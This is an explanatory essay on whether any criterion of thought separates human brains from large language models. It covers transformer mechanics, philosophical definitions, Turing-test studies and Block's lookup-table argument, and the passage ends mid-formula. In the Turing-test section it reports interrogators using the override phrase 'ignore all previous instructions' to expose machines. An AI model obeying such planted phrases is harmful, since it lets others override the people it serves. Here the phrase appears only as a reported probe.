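# Is there a definition of thought that human brains meet and large language models do not?

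## What is being compared when a language model is set beside a brain

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They can hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, but people disagree about whether any of this amounts to thinking. Those who say it doesn't usually have in mind a criterion for thought that they believe human brains meet and language models don't, such as having experiences, being in contact with the things one's words refer to, having goals of one's own, or being alive. Whether any criterion does separate the two is partly a philosophical question and partly a factual one, which scientists can investigate by studying brains and the inner workings of the models.

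Any answer depends on what "language model" and "brain" refer to. "Language model" can mean a file of numbers, a single calculation, a conversation, or a system that works alone for a day, and "brain" can mean the organ or the person who has it.

### How a language model works

Language models are artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected units loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, written P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be".

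Nearly all large models use a design called the transformer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses the example "Michael Jordan plays". If each word is treated as one token, the network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "Jordan" is the same whether the text is about an athlete or a country. The vectors then go up through a stack of layers, where two operations alternate.

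Attention moves information between positions. For each token, the network computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The closer the match between the query at "Jordan" and the key at "Michael", the more of the value at "Michael" goes into the vector at "Jordan". Position i receives the sum of a_ij v_j over all positions j up to and including i, where v_j is the value at position j. For each i, the shares a_ij add up to one and are proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where q_i is the query at position i, k_j is the key at position j, and d is the number of entries in each query or key vector.

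Between rounds of attention, a second kind of layer works on each position separately. In the example, it combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a pattern for the athlete, which activates a pattern for playing basketball that training has stored in the weights. Attention in a later layer carries that pattern to the position of "plays". A final step converts the vector there into probabilities for the next token, and "basketball" gets one of the highest. One run from text to prediction is called a forward pass. The program then picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

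Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A great deal of information moves this way, even in Llama 3 70B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones. It has 80 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values operating in parallel. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that its prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to the 100 earlier positions, each link carrying 128 numbers.

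In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over text that can total trillions of words and adjusts the weights to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave that token, so the penalty is zero when P is 1 and grows as P shrinks. The resulting model can continue any text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, developers make it usable by training it further on example conversations and then on human rankings of its answers.

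Many recent models go through another round of training, which rewards correct solutions to problems. This training produces the chain of thought, text that a model writes before its answer and then reads as further input. Millière and Buckner explain that the chain of thought lets models solve problems whose steps depend on one another and which no single forward pass could solve. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks, described it to Mounk as "almost literally the model talking to itself". He also warned that it is an incomplete guide to the underlying computation.

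An agent is a model plus a harness, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls it. The harness is ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, carries out the commands in its output, returns the results as new text and keeps records. The model's weights normally don't change during this process.

### What is different about a brain

In broad outline, a brain works similarly to a language model. The psychologists Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, whose book *The Emergent Mind* is the subject of an article on the website Science and Culture, say that both have simple units, connections whose strengths change with learning, and knowledge spread over many units. But they estimate that a model is trained on about 100,000 times as much text as a person reads in a lifetime.

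Three differences between brains and language models matter for the proposed criteria for thought. First, a region of the cortex that receives signals from another usually sends signals back, so activity can circulate without waiting for new input. Second, brains learn during use. A person who is told once that Jane's sister Mary has a baby named Allen will probably remember it next week. A chatbot can work out from the same sentence that Jane is Allen's aunt, but it retains nothing of this after the conversation closes unless an outside program has saved it. Third, a brain has to keep a body alive by regulating breathing, temperature and the supply of energy, and failure at this is fatal.

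### Do brains think, or do people?

Some philosophers hold that brains do not think at all. The best-known argument for this comes from a neuroscientist and a philosopher, Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*. They argue that words such as "think" and "believe" are tied to the behaviour that gives us grounds for using them, so it makes sense to apply these words, truly or falsely, only to things that could behave in such ways. A child who thinks the cat is under the sofa can walk over, look, and be puzzled to find no cat, but a brain can do none of this. They conclude that the child thinks, and that saying the child's brain thinks gives a part a property that belongs to the whole, like saying that an aeroplane's engines fly. Bennett and Hacker call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They do not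 deny that people need working brains to think.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the usual reply, that some brain processes are so much like guessing and deciding that scientists may reasonably stretch the words to cover them. Bennett and Hacker answer that saying a brain region "sort of" believes something explains nothing. John Searle argues instead that Bennett and Hacker confuse the evidence for a mental state with the state itself, and that thinking takes place in the brain much as digestion takes place in the stomach. In *Do Brains Think?*, Humphries finds that Searle's charge fails because Bennett and Hacker accept that an animal can be in pain without showing it. Humphries is more persuaded by the philosopher W. V. Quine's idea that no sharp line separates questions of meaning from questions of fact. If Quine is right, discoveries about the brain could change what the word "think"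 properly applies to.

The dispute affects the comparison with machines less than one might expect. *Does the Brain Think?* (2022) proposes reading "the brain thinks" as a figure of speech in which the part stands for the whole, as "hired hands" stands for workers. On this reading, the statement is about a human being, and nobody in the debate doubts that human beings think. A criterion that "brains meet" is then one that people meet because of their brains.

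The argument is awkward to use against machines. Bennett and Hacker say that ascribing thought to computers is also a mistake, but not that it is the same mistake. Their reason is that computers lack the grasp of concepts and rules that real calculation requires. This is a further criterion, which needs its own defence. On behaviour alone, a chatbot arguably has a better claim to thought than a brain does. Bennett and Hacker allow that a small girl believes, in an attenuated sense, that her father is a doctor, partly because she says so and can answer the question "Where is the doctor?" A chatbot can answer questions, which a brain cannot, although it cannot walk across a room as the girl can.

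### Which part of a language model?

If the whole person is the right unit on the human side, a model's stored weights are a poor counterpart. They do nothing until someone runs them, and they resemble a complete map of a brain's connections more than a working brain. The hardware is no better a match, since Beckmann and Butlin note that successive turns of one conversation may run on servers in different states, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

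The philosopher David Chalmers concludes in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. A virtual entity in this sense can still be real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post on Chalmers's view, gives the example of an online shopping cart, which keeps its contents and responds reliably even though no single machine holds it.

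Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that even this is an illusion. In his view, little more than the transcript connects one forward pass to the next, and that is not enough to make a lasting thinker. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the keys and values from earlier tokens carry over far more than the transcript does. They cite a model that was composing a rhyme, where a pattern for the closing word "rabbit" was active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to it. This is a good reply, but it does not settle Birch's worry, because by their own account a second server with the same weights can rebuild essentially the same internal state from the transcript alone.

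The three philosophers also disagree about what happens when a service switches models halfway through a chat. The new model must reprocess the transcript with different weights, and it may settle on a different rhyme. Chalmers counts one continuing thread, while Beckmann and Butlin count a succession of minds. They also suggest that the stable characters a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant, might help show where one mind ends and another begins.

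For most purposes, the fair comparison is between a living person with a working brain and one running conversation on one set of weights, including any chain of thought. When tools and saved records make a difference, the better match for the person is an agent, meaning the model together with those tools and records, since people also use notebooks. A claim that is true of one of these systems can easily be false of another, as when "it remembers nothing from yesterday" is true of a bare model but not of an agent with saved records.

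### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner reject the popular argument that a language model cannot be thinking because it only predicts the next word. They call this inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It overlooks post-training, which optimises a model for things other than prediction. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. For instance, one good way to predict the last line of a calculation is to do the calculation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes an earlier version of the point about similar dismissals, such as the claim that models merely perform statistics or linear algebra.

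The same reasoning would show that people cannot think, because neurons only fire. No single neuron thinks, yet Suri and McClelland hold that the human mind emerges from the interaction of neurons. A correct description of a system's small steps therefore doesn't settle whether the whole system thinks. Having parts that interact doesn't show that a system thinks either, since a thermostat has them and does not think.

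The slogan is partly right about the pressures of training. Van Duijn and colleagues report an experiment by Tom McCoy and others in which GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, had to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded in 51% of cases when the answer was a probable sentence and in 13% when the answer was an improbable one, though the cipher was no harder. People also overlook typos in predictable sentences, but a gap this wide suggests that the model's grasp of the task was far from robust. Models trained to reason do much better, yet the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy. So the training objective helps predict where a model will make mistakes, but it does not show what the model is unable to do.

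### Performance, competence and looking inside

We can't tell directly from either 51% or 13% whether GPT-4 could decode the cipher. Cognitive scientists separate performance, what someone does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying capacity. Performance can understate or overstate competence. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the question is confusingly worded, and a model without post-training may fail one because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability. A model may also succeed without the capacity being tested, because the questions were in its training data or because a superficial pattern happens to point to the right answers. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against reading human qualities into a model too readily, and equally against holding it to standards that people would not meet.

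Researchers can examine the internal activity that produces a neural network's test scores, as well as the scores themselves. Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent speaker continues with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. If a model does the same, researchers can test whether it keeps track of the subject's number. They record its internal activity on many sentences and train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from this activity alone whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activity contains that information.

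Information that a probe finds in a model's internal activity might still play no part in the model's output. A powerful probe can even learn to solve the problem itself, so its success may reveal little about the model. Researchers therefore intervene by deliberately changing the internal activity. When they erased the information about grammatical number, models became worse at choosing the right verb, which is strong evidence that the models had been using it. A finer test is possible when a model wrongly picks a plural verb and the probe reads "plural" for a singular subject. Researchers can then shift the activity towards "singular" and see whether the model picks the correct verb.

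Neuroscientists rarely have this kind of access. According to Bau, they can spend five years looking at a handful of neurons, whereas a computer scientist can record billions of signals from a network in minutes. But interventions require access to the weights, which companies often keep private, so most of this work is on small models and narrow tasks. Agents are the systems that most resemble a person at work, but van Duijn and colleagues found almost no evidence from inside their networks, so researchers have to rely mostly on behaviour.

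## What makes a definition of thought fair

A probe can show that a network tracks whether a subject is singular or plural, but whether this counts as thinking depends on what "thinking" means. People often disagree about the meaning without noticing, because the word has several senses and they expect different things from a definition.

### Senses of "think"

Suppose Ana is washing up when it occurs to her that she left the car unlocked. This thought happens at a particular moment. Ana also thinks that Lisbon is in Portugal, even when she is asleep, because thinking something in this sense means believing it. On her way to the car, she thinks about how to get a sofa up the stairs. This is working something out, which takes time, has an aim and can go wrong. Later, on the bus, her mind drifts from the sofa to a cousin's wedding and then to the sea. Daydreaming is also thinking, though it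 has no aim and so cannot fail.

A machine might do some of these things and not others. A chess program arguably works out its next move, but nobody supposes that it daydreams. Some writers use the word "thought" more broadly still. Descartes applied it to everything in us that we are aware of, including sensations such as a toothache. If one person uses Descartes's definition and denies that chess programs think, and another says they do think because they work out moves, the two may not disagree. Most of the argument over language models is about working things out and the thoughts that occur along the way.

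The noun "thought" can also mean what someone thinks, as opposed to the act of thinking it. The German logician Gottlob Frege made this use famous in a 1918 essay. One person's mental image of a triangle is private, but Pythagoras's theorem is the same thought for everyone who grasps it, and in Frege's view it was true before anyone grasped it. He concluded that thoughts belong to a "third realm", separate from both physical things and the contents of minds. Readers can use the distinction without believing in this realm. A geometry textbook contains sentences that express thoughts in Frege's sense, even though the textbook doesn't think. So the fact that a model's output expresses thoughts doesn't show that the model had any.

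### Four kinds of definition

Dictionaries report how people use a word, and these reports are true or false depending on whether people do use it that way. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that a Merriam-Webster dictionary of 1958 included "unintelligent" in one of its definitions of "machine". By that definition, an intelligent machine was a contradiction in terms, but this was a fact about English rather than about what machines could do. Usage also changes. When the mathematician Alan Turing wrote about "computers" in 1936, he meant people who calculate, but by 1950 he was distinguishing human computers from digital ones.

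A stipulation is a speaker's statement of how they will use a word. If a researcher writes that "thinking" will mean producing intermediate text before an answer, nobody can show that the definition is false. But we can't conclude anything from it about thinking in any older sense.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a third kind of definition, which he called explication. It replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that does the same work better. Carnap gave four criteria for a good replacement:

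- It is similar enough to the old concept to serve in most of the cases where people used the old one.
- It comes with exact rules for its use.
- It is fruitful, meaning that it lets people state many general laws or theorems.
- It is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap's example of explication was "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, but zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that didn't. The new concept was less similar to the old one than it could have been, but much more fruitful, because the animals it grouped had far more in common. An explication can be better or worse than its alternatives, but it isn't true or false in the way a report of usage is.

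Rapaport quotes a definition of intelligence that the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed in 1969. On their account, an intelligent entity has an adequate model of the world, can use it to answer a wide variety of questions, can get more information when it needs to, and can act in the world as its goals demand and its physical abilities permit. Each part still needs to be made more precise, including what the model must be adequate for, but the definition gives an investigator something to look for.

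The fourth kind of definition is an account of a natural kind, a group whose members share an underlying nature that people can discover. For thousands of years, people had samples of gold and a word for it but could not have said what it was. Scientists later found that gold atoms have 79 protons. Fool's gold was never gold, no matter how many people called it gold.

In *On the Nature of Intelligence* (2009), the philosopher Paul Churchland argues that the fuss over Turing's test has distracted people from the need for a theory of what conscious intelligence is, as opposed to a way of recognising it. He compares intelligence to the function y = x². Nobody could write out all the pairs of numbers that belong to the function, since there are infinitely many, but a short procedure (multiply x by itself) generates any pair. Intelligent behaviour also consists of endlessly many suitable responses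 to endlessly many situations. Perhaps the only illuminating way to say what makes them suitable is to find the procedure that produces them.

This approach has two risks. The samples may share no single nature, as with jade, a name that covers two different minerals. The samples also don't determine the level at which to look for a shared nature. Every undisputed thinker so far has had a brain made of cells, but those brains may also all carry out similar computations. An account based on cells will exclude language models, while one based on computations might not.

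Different kinds of definition are open to different objections. A survey of speakers can refute a definition that reports how people use the word "think", and experiments can refute one that describes thought as a natural kind. It is misleading to stipulate a meaning for "think" and then present the conclusion that machines do or do not think as a discovery.

### A decision about words?

Some of the best-known writers on the subject have held that there is nothing to discover about whether machines think. Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if the answer lay in the common use of the words, a Gallup poll could find it, which he considered absurd. He instead asked whether a digital computer could do well in the imitation game, a test of conversation. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".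 Yet he predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

Turing may have hoped to help this change along. Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper quotes Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, who said Turing meant the paper more as propaganda than as a penetrating contribution to philosophy.

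Turing's forecast has two parts, the use of words and educated opinion, which Rapaport separated in *How to Pass a Turing Test* (2000). By 2026 he finds that the use of words has changed. Ordinary people talk to language models every day, and few still hold that a computer can't think just because it is a machine. He thinks educated opinion is at least divided. Rapaport also describes two ways the words could have changed. A word can come to cover a broader class of things, as "fly" now covers aircraft as well as birds, and aircraft really do fly. Or people can just get used to a way of talking, as they did with "smartphone", though nobody believes the phones are smart. A survey of usage would not distinguish these cases, so the success of Turing's forecast about words doesn't settle whether the machines think.

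In *The Annotation Game* (2008), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objects that Turing replaced a question about thinking, which is an internal state, with one about what a machine can do, which we can observe. Turing saw part of this difficulty. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the imitation game well. That answer is a reasonable defence of the game as a test, but in giving it Turing conceded that the game doesn't define thinking.

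In *Robots* (1964), the philosopher Hilary Putnam made the most careful argument that the question calls for a decision. He asked whether a robot could be conscious, using "conscious" broadly to cover having thoughts, feelings, attitudes and character traits. He imagined a robot, Oscar, that is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the same psychological laws apply to both. He examined the arguments on each side and found that they all fail.

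One argument against calling Oscar conscious is that a robot only plays back behaviour as a gramophone record plays music, so anyone who laughs at its joke is really enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam replied that this overlooks robots that learn. Someone who builds such a robot has invented a system that may one day produce jokes, not the jokes themselves. He also objected that all the usual arguments of this type rely on the robot's being manufactured and deterministic, and we could conceivably discover that we are too. If the arguments were sound, that discovery would show that we had never been conscious. Putnam thought the arguments for calling Oscar conscious also fail, because nothing in the meaning of the words forces us to call him that.

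In his positive argument, Putnam imagines that the robots build machines of their own, and that a robot philosopher wonders whether these machines are conscious. The philosopher already knows all about their construction and psychology. Putnam thought it clear that the philosopher has no further fact to find, and that we are in exactly the same position with robots. So the question of whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, and until we do, it is neither true nor false that they are conscious.

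The weak point is the claim that there is no further fact beyond construction and psychology. Anyone who thinks felt experience is such a fact will reject the claim for the second-generation machines as well as for Oscar. The philosopher Rogers Albritton, commenting on Putnam's paper, also doubted the starting point, because the idea of a robot with our psychology depends on many assumptions about us that may not be true.

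Even if Putnam is right about Oscar, his argument does not apply to current language models. He stipulates that Oscar shares our psychology, but whether a language model does has to be investigated. GPT-4's trouble decoding ciphers when the answer is an improbable sentence suggests some large differences. Much remains to be discovered before only a decision is left.

The slogan for this outlook comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *The threats to computing science* (1984), he complained that Turing and other founders of computing had confused the young field about its subject, and said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". The linguist Noam Chomsky makes the same comparison in *Turing on the "Imitation Game"* (2009), adds the question of whether space shuttles "fly", and calls these "idle questions". English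 speakers happen to say that aeroplanes fly and that submarines don't swim, but they could have spoken otherwise without changing any fact about aeroplanes or submarines.

He considers it a serious scientific question whether the brain uses certain computations to understand English. A machine that imitates people may serve as a theory of how they do it, to be judged like any other theory. But once we know how the machine works, he thinks the further question of whether it *really* understands English is idle.

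### Why some decisions are better than others

Nintil's blog post *All aboard the Turing Submarine* gives Dijkstra the obvious reply that whether submarines swim depends on how we define swimming. If swimming means moving through water by moving parts of one's body, then it is a fact that submarines don't swim. This is correct but is a limited reply, because Dijkstra could answer that nobody has a reason to care which definition we pick.

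People have a reason to care whether something thinks, because they draw conclusions from the answer. If they believe that it does, they may expect it to notice when it contradicts itself, or to apply what it has learned to a new problem. They may also trust its advice, blame it for bad advice, or wonder whether they are wronging it. By contrast, a naval officer who already knows a submarine's speed, depth and range would not expect anything more of it if told that it swims.

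Rapaport gives a small example of how this goes wrong. He searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, and an AI-written summary described an American actor and comedian who was also an associate professor of science and technology policy. Rapaport was impressed until he found that the summary had combined two men with the same name. A human researcher would probably have found the combination odd enough to check, so readers who take the summary for the work of a thinker may assume that someone checked it.

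Rapaport concludes that whether we take a model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is, because the social and moral consequences follow from how we treat the model. Those consequences do follow from our treatment, but treating a model as a thinker also means expecting certain things of it, and the treatment doesn't make those expectations come true. If the model keeps failing to meet them, we have drawn the boundary between what thinks and what doesn't in a bad place.

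Chomsky and Putnam both say things that support the view that reasons bear on whether we extend words like "think" to machines. Chomsky quotes John Locke's remark that "person" is "a forensic term", used to assign actions and their merit, and he says that we attribute such things as murder and honourable action to persons, or to whatever we regard as similar enough. But if so much accountability depends on these words, the decision to extend them is hardly idle. Putnam argued that we must decide, and he preferred not to refuse consciousness to the robot Oscar merely because his parts are hard and ours are soft. Refusing on that ground seemed to him as silly as discriminating between people by skin colour, and if the choice can be criticised in that way, reasons bear on it.

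Comfortable consequences are not a good reason to choose a definition of thought. Turing mocked what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. A good definition identifies the feature that makes our expectations of thinkers reliable, and we have to accept the result when we apply it to machines.

### Four tests for a criterion

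The following tests help to tell a fair criterion from one that somebody has built to reach a verdict:

1. Independent support: there is a case for the criterion that does not mention language models.
2. Equal evidence: it holds brains and models to the same standard of evidence.
3. No thinker left out: every human being who plainly thinks meets it.
4. No non-thinker let in: nothing that plainly does not think meets it.

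A criterion passes the test of independent support if there is some reason to accept it besides the fact that it excludes large language models. It can pass even if someone first thought of it while arguing about chatbots. For example, it might also explain the difference between solving a problem and reciting a solution. Turing collected examples of things that people said no machine would ever do, including falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream, and remarked that people usually offered no support for these claims. Rapaport's list of eighteen things that an intelligent system should do, such as making plans and revising beliefs, is in a better position because it extends a list he published in 1995, long before there were large language models to exclude.

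It is easy to hold machines and people to different standards of evidence by accident. An old objection to machine intelligence cites theorems by Kurt Gödel, Turing and others showing that for any given computer there are questions it cannot answer correctly. Turing replied that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. The same thing happens today when critics object that a model's explanation of its own answer may not describe what produced the answer. That is a real finding about models, but Rapaport notes that people invent explanations too. Some patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected give fluent but false reasons for what they have just done. Anyone who concludes from unreliable self-explanation that a model does not think must conclude the same about these patients.

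We can hold humans and models to the same standard by looking for the explanation that best accounts for everything we know about each. Turing observed that we never prove that other people think and rely instead on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". We also know that other people have bodies and histories much like our own, and that a model was trained on an enormous number of human descriptions of thinking. When a person and a model both say "I'm not sure, let me think", the words are weaker evidence of thought in the model's case, because it could have learned the phrase without learning to do what it describes.

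A fair definition of thought must include every thinker, not only healthy adults who can talk. A criterion that requires speech would exclude people who cannot speak after a stroke but still plan their day and play chess. One that requires new lasting memories would exclude people with severe amnesia who can follow an argument and object to it. Rapaport says that a system must remember what people tell it, but also that it need not have every item on his list. This avoids the problem but makes the list less exact.

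A definition of thinking is too broad if it includes things that plainly do not think, such as thermostats and pocket calculators. It should also exclude the engineer Claude Shannon's mechanical mice, which modelled a psychological theory of conditioning. Putnam said that the mice had a psychology in his thin sense, but that nobody would contend they were alive or conscious.

Language models can't serve as examples of things that plainly think or plainly don't, because counting them as either assumes the answer. Other examples that seem plain can turn out to be wrong, as when whales were considered fish, but overturning one takes a very good theory.

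Which of the last two tests applies depends on the claim. If someone says only that a feature is necessary for thought, the claim can still be true if thermostats have the feature too, because a necessary feature need not be enough for thought. Thinkers who lack a feature are likewise no objection to someone who says only that it is sufficient. A full definition has to pass both tests. But a single necessary condition is enough to exclude language models if people meet it, models don't, and there is good reason to believe it is necessary.

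### Two definitions that fail

Taken literally, the definition "thinking is what neurons do" is far too broad, because neurons in the gut control the movement of food and neurons in the spinal cord pull a hand off a hot stove. The natural fix, "thinking is what neurons do when somebody thinks", is true but circular.

Defining thought as some activity, still to be specified, that only neurons can carry out would exclude language models, but the definition needs a reason why neurons matter, such as something they do that silicon chips cannot. The fact that every known thinker has neurons is weak support, because for most of history every known flier was an animal, yet machines can also fly. If neurons do something relevant that chips cannot, that activity is the real criterion, and we can ask directly whether models perform it. Without such a reason, the definition has no support beyond the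 fact that it excludes machines.

The definition "thinking is prediction" favors language models, because predicting text is what they do. It has independent support from an influential family of theories in neuroscience, which hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. But the definition would also include a machine of brass wheels and pulleys that Lord Kelvin designed in the 1870s to predict the tides, which plainly did not think. It may also leave out some thinking, since someone who proves that there is no largest prime number is not obviously predicting anything. Stretching "prediction" to cover the proof would make the definition include more machines as well.

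Both definitions have much the same flaw as the slogan that a model only predicts the next word. Rapaport compares the slogan to saying he is "firing neurons" when someone asks what he is doing as he writes an essay.

A criterion could pass all four tests and still exclude language models. Its defenders could answer the charge of moving the goalposts, because they could argue for the criterion entirely from undisputed cases, and the exclusion of models would follow from facts about how models work. That exclusion would be a finding, like the finding that whales are not fish. It would also be open to correction, since engineers could use the criterion to see what to change, and a later model that met it would have to count as thinking. A criterion that passed the tests and included models would deserve the same respect from people who dislike the result.

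Two criteria could both be fair and still lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model thinks. They would not necessarily contradict each other, because one may be a good account of working something out and the other a good account of having beliefs, and a model could do the first without having the second.

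## Conversation and problem solving as the criterion

The oldest proposed criterion for thought is behaviour, especially conversation. In 1637, René Descartes wrote that someone might build a machine that utters words, but not one that could "give an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", as even the dullest people can. Millière and Buckner open their survey with this claim because language models appear to refute it. Descartes's second test was whether a machine's abilities extended as widely as a person's. He thought it might do some things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, which would show that it was not acting from understanding. People still use both tests when they cite a chatbot's fluent answers as evidence that it thinks, or its strange mistakes as evidence that it doesn't.

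The behavioural criterion has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, thinking is just the ability to behave in certain ways, so anything that converses and solves problems as a thinking person does is thinking. In the weak form, such behaviour is evidence of thought, but other facts can outweigh it. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011), the strong form seems to confuse having excellent evidence for something with its being true. A wet pavement is excellent evidence of rain, but a street-cleaning lorry can also wet a pavement. Learning how a chatbot produces its answers could change the verdict on whether it thinks under the weak form, but not under the strong form.

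### Can people tell models from humans?

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen ran Turing's imitation game in its usual modern form. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both try to seem human, and after five minutes the interrogator says which one is the person. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, and analysed 1,023 games. Interrogators who can't tell the two apart should choose the machine as the person about half the time.

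Some models received little more than background information, such as recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. Jones and Bergen later ran 15-minute games with 205 online participants, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

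| Machine | Persona | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | yes | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) moved the game to three-minute group chats, with 17 people and 19 models spread over rooms of four. People still sometimes mistook a model for a human.

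A machine can pass such a test because its messages contain no clue to their source or because the interrogators miss the clues. To separate these explanations, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected answers from people and models about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Human judges who saw one answer from a person and one from GPT-5 were only somewhat better than chance at telling which was which. A simple statistical model using features such as typos, punctuation and length was right 92.5% of the time, and GPT-5 was a much better judge than people were. The study used written answers rather than live chats, but it shows that people can overlook large differences.

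Most interrogators also asked nothing that takes much thought to answer. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. This was mostly "friendly conversation" and rarely "aggressive probing", terms Rapaport borrows from Daniel Dennett. The few interrogators who typed nonsense, or tried tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate. Not knowing something that an AI would know was one of the more reliable signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

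If the test measures humanlikeness, failing it is also poor evidence that a machine doesn't think. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a spoken version of the test in which judges took the best English-speaking system for a human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for human speakers. An unnatural voice could explain much of that gap.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Since human judges are so fallible, a defender of the strong form would do better to leave them out of the definition. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), does this on the defender's behalf. He considers defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, and grants for the sake of argument that we can say what "sensible" means without mentioning intelligence. He speaks of a capacity because a paralysed person may be intelligent but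 unable to reply. He then argues that even this definition fails. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes the central passages, and the argument goes like this:

1. In a typed conversation of limited length, only finitely many exchanges are possible.
2. Programmers could in principle list every exchange in which one party's replies are all sensible.
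3. A very simple machine could converse by finding the listed exchanges that begin the way the current conversation has begun, picking one of them, and typing its next line.
4. That machine could reply sensibly to anything a person typed.
5. The machine does not think.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for thought.

Most of the dispute is about the fifth step. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers.

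One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose a conversation uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and lasts 100 tokens in total, which is only a few sentences. There are 50,000^100 possible exchanges, or about 10^470, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A smaller table would store only one sensible reply to each thing the person might type. If the person types half of the tokens, that table still needs about 50,000^50, or 10^235, entries.

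The lecture notes *The Mind as Computer* quote Block's answer that the machine need only be logically possible. This answers the strong form well, because a claim about what thinking *is* should hold for imaginary machines as well as real ones. It doesn't answer the weak form. McDermott reports Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's view that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that did well in the imitation game would think. Anything in the actual world that converses well for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

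Another objection in the notes is that any finite machine would eventually be exposed as a machine. This is true of Block's machine, because its table has no entries beyond its time limit. But Block could make the table long enough to cover a human lifetime, and people's conversations are also finite.

McDermott rejects the fifth step. Suppose that cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could speed the program up by working out its replies in advance, until only a table remained. McDermott argues that if we were willing to say the original program had mental states, we should say the same of the faster version. This shows that "it's only a table" is too quick a dismissal. But working out replies in advance may just move the thinking to an earlier time. A printed multiplication table gives correct answers because somebody once multiplied the numbers,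 and the table itself doesn't multiply anything.

The fifth step therefore seems more likely than not, which counts against the strong form. It doesn't follow that a thinker must work the way we do. Block imagines Martians who behave just like humans and share our culture, but whose minds process information very differently. He thinks denying them intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". But some kinds of process, such as looking up a reply, are not thinking, however good the replies are.

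### How much a model can memorise

People who call language models parrots sometimes suggest that the models are close to being such tables. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store. They didn't simply count how often a model repeats its training text, because a model might give the right value for 2^100 by calculating it. They asked instead how much shorter a description of the text could be with the help of the trained model. For a text x, a reference model θ that captures the general patterns in the data, and a trained model θ̂, the amount memorised is

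H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂),

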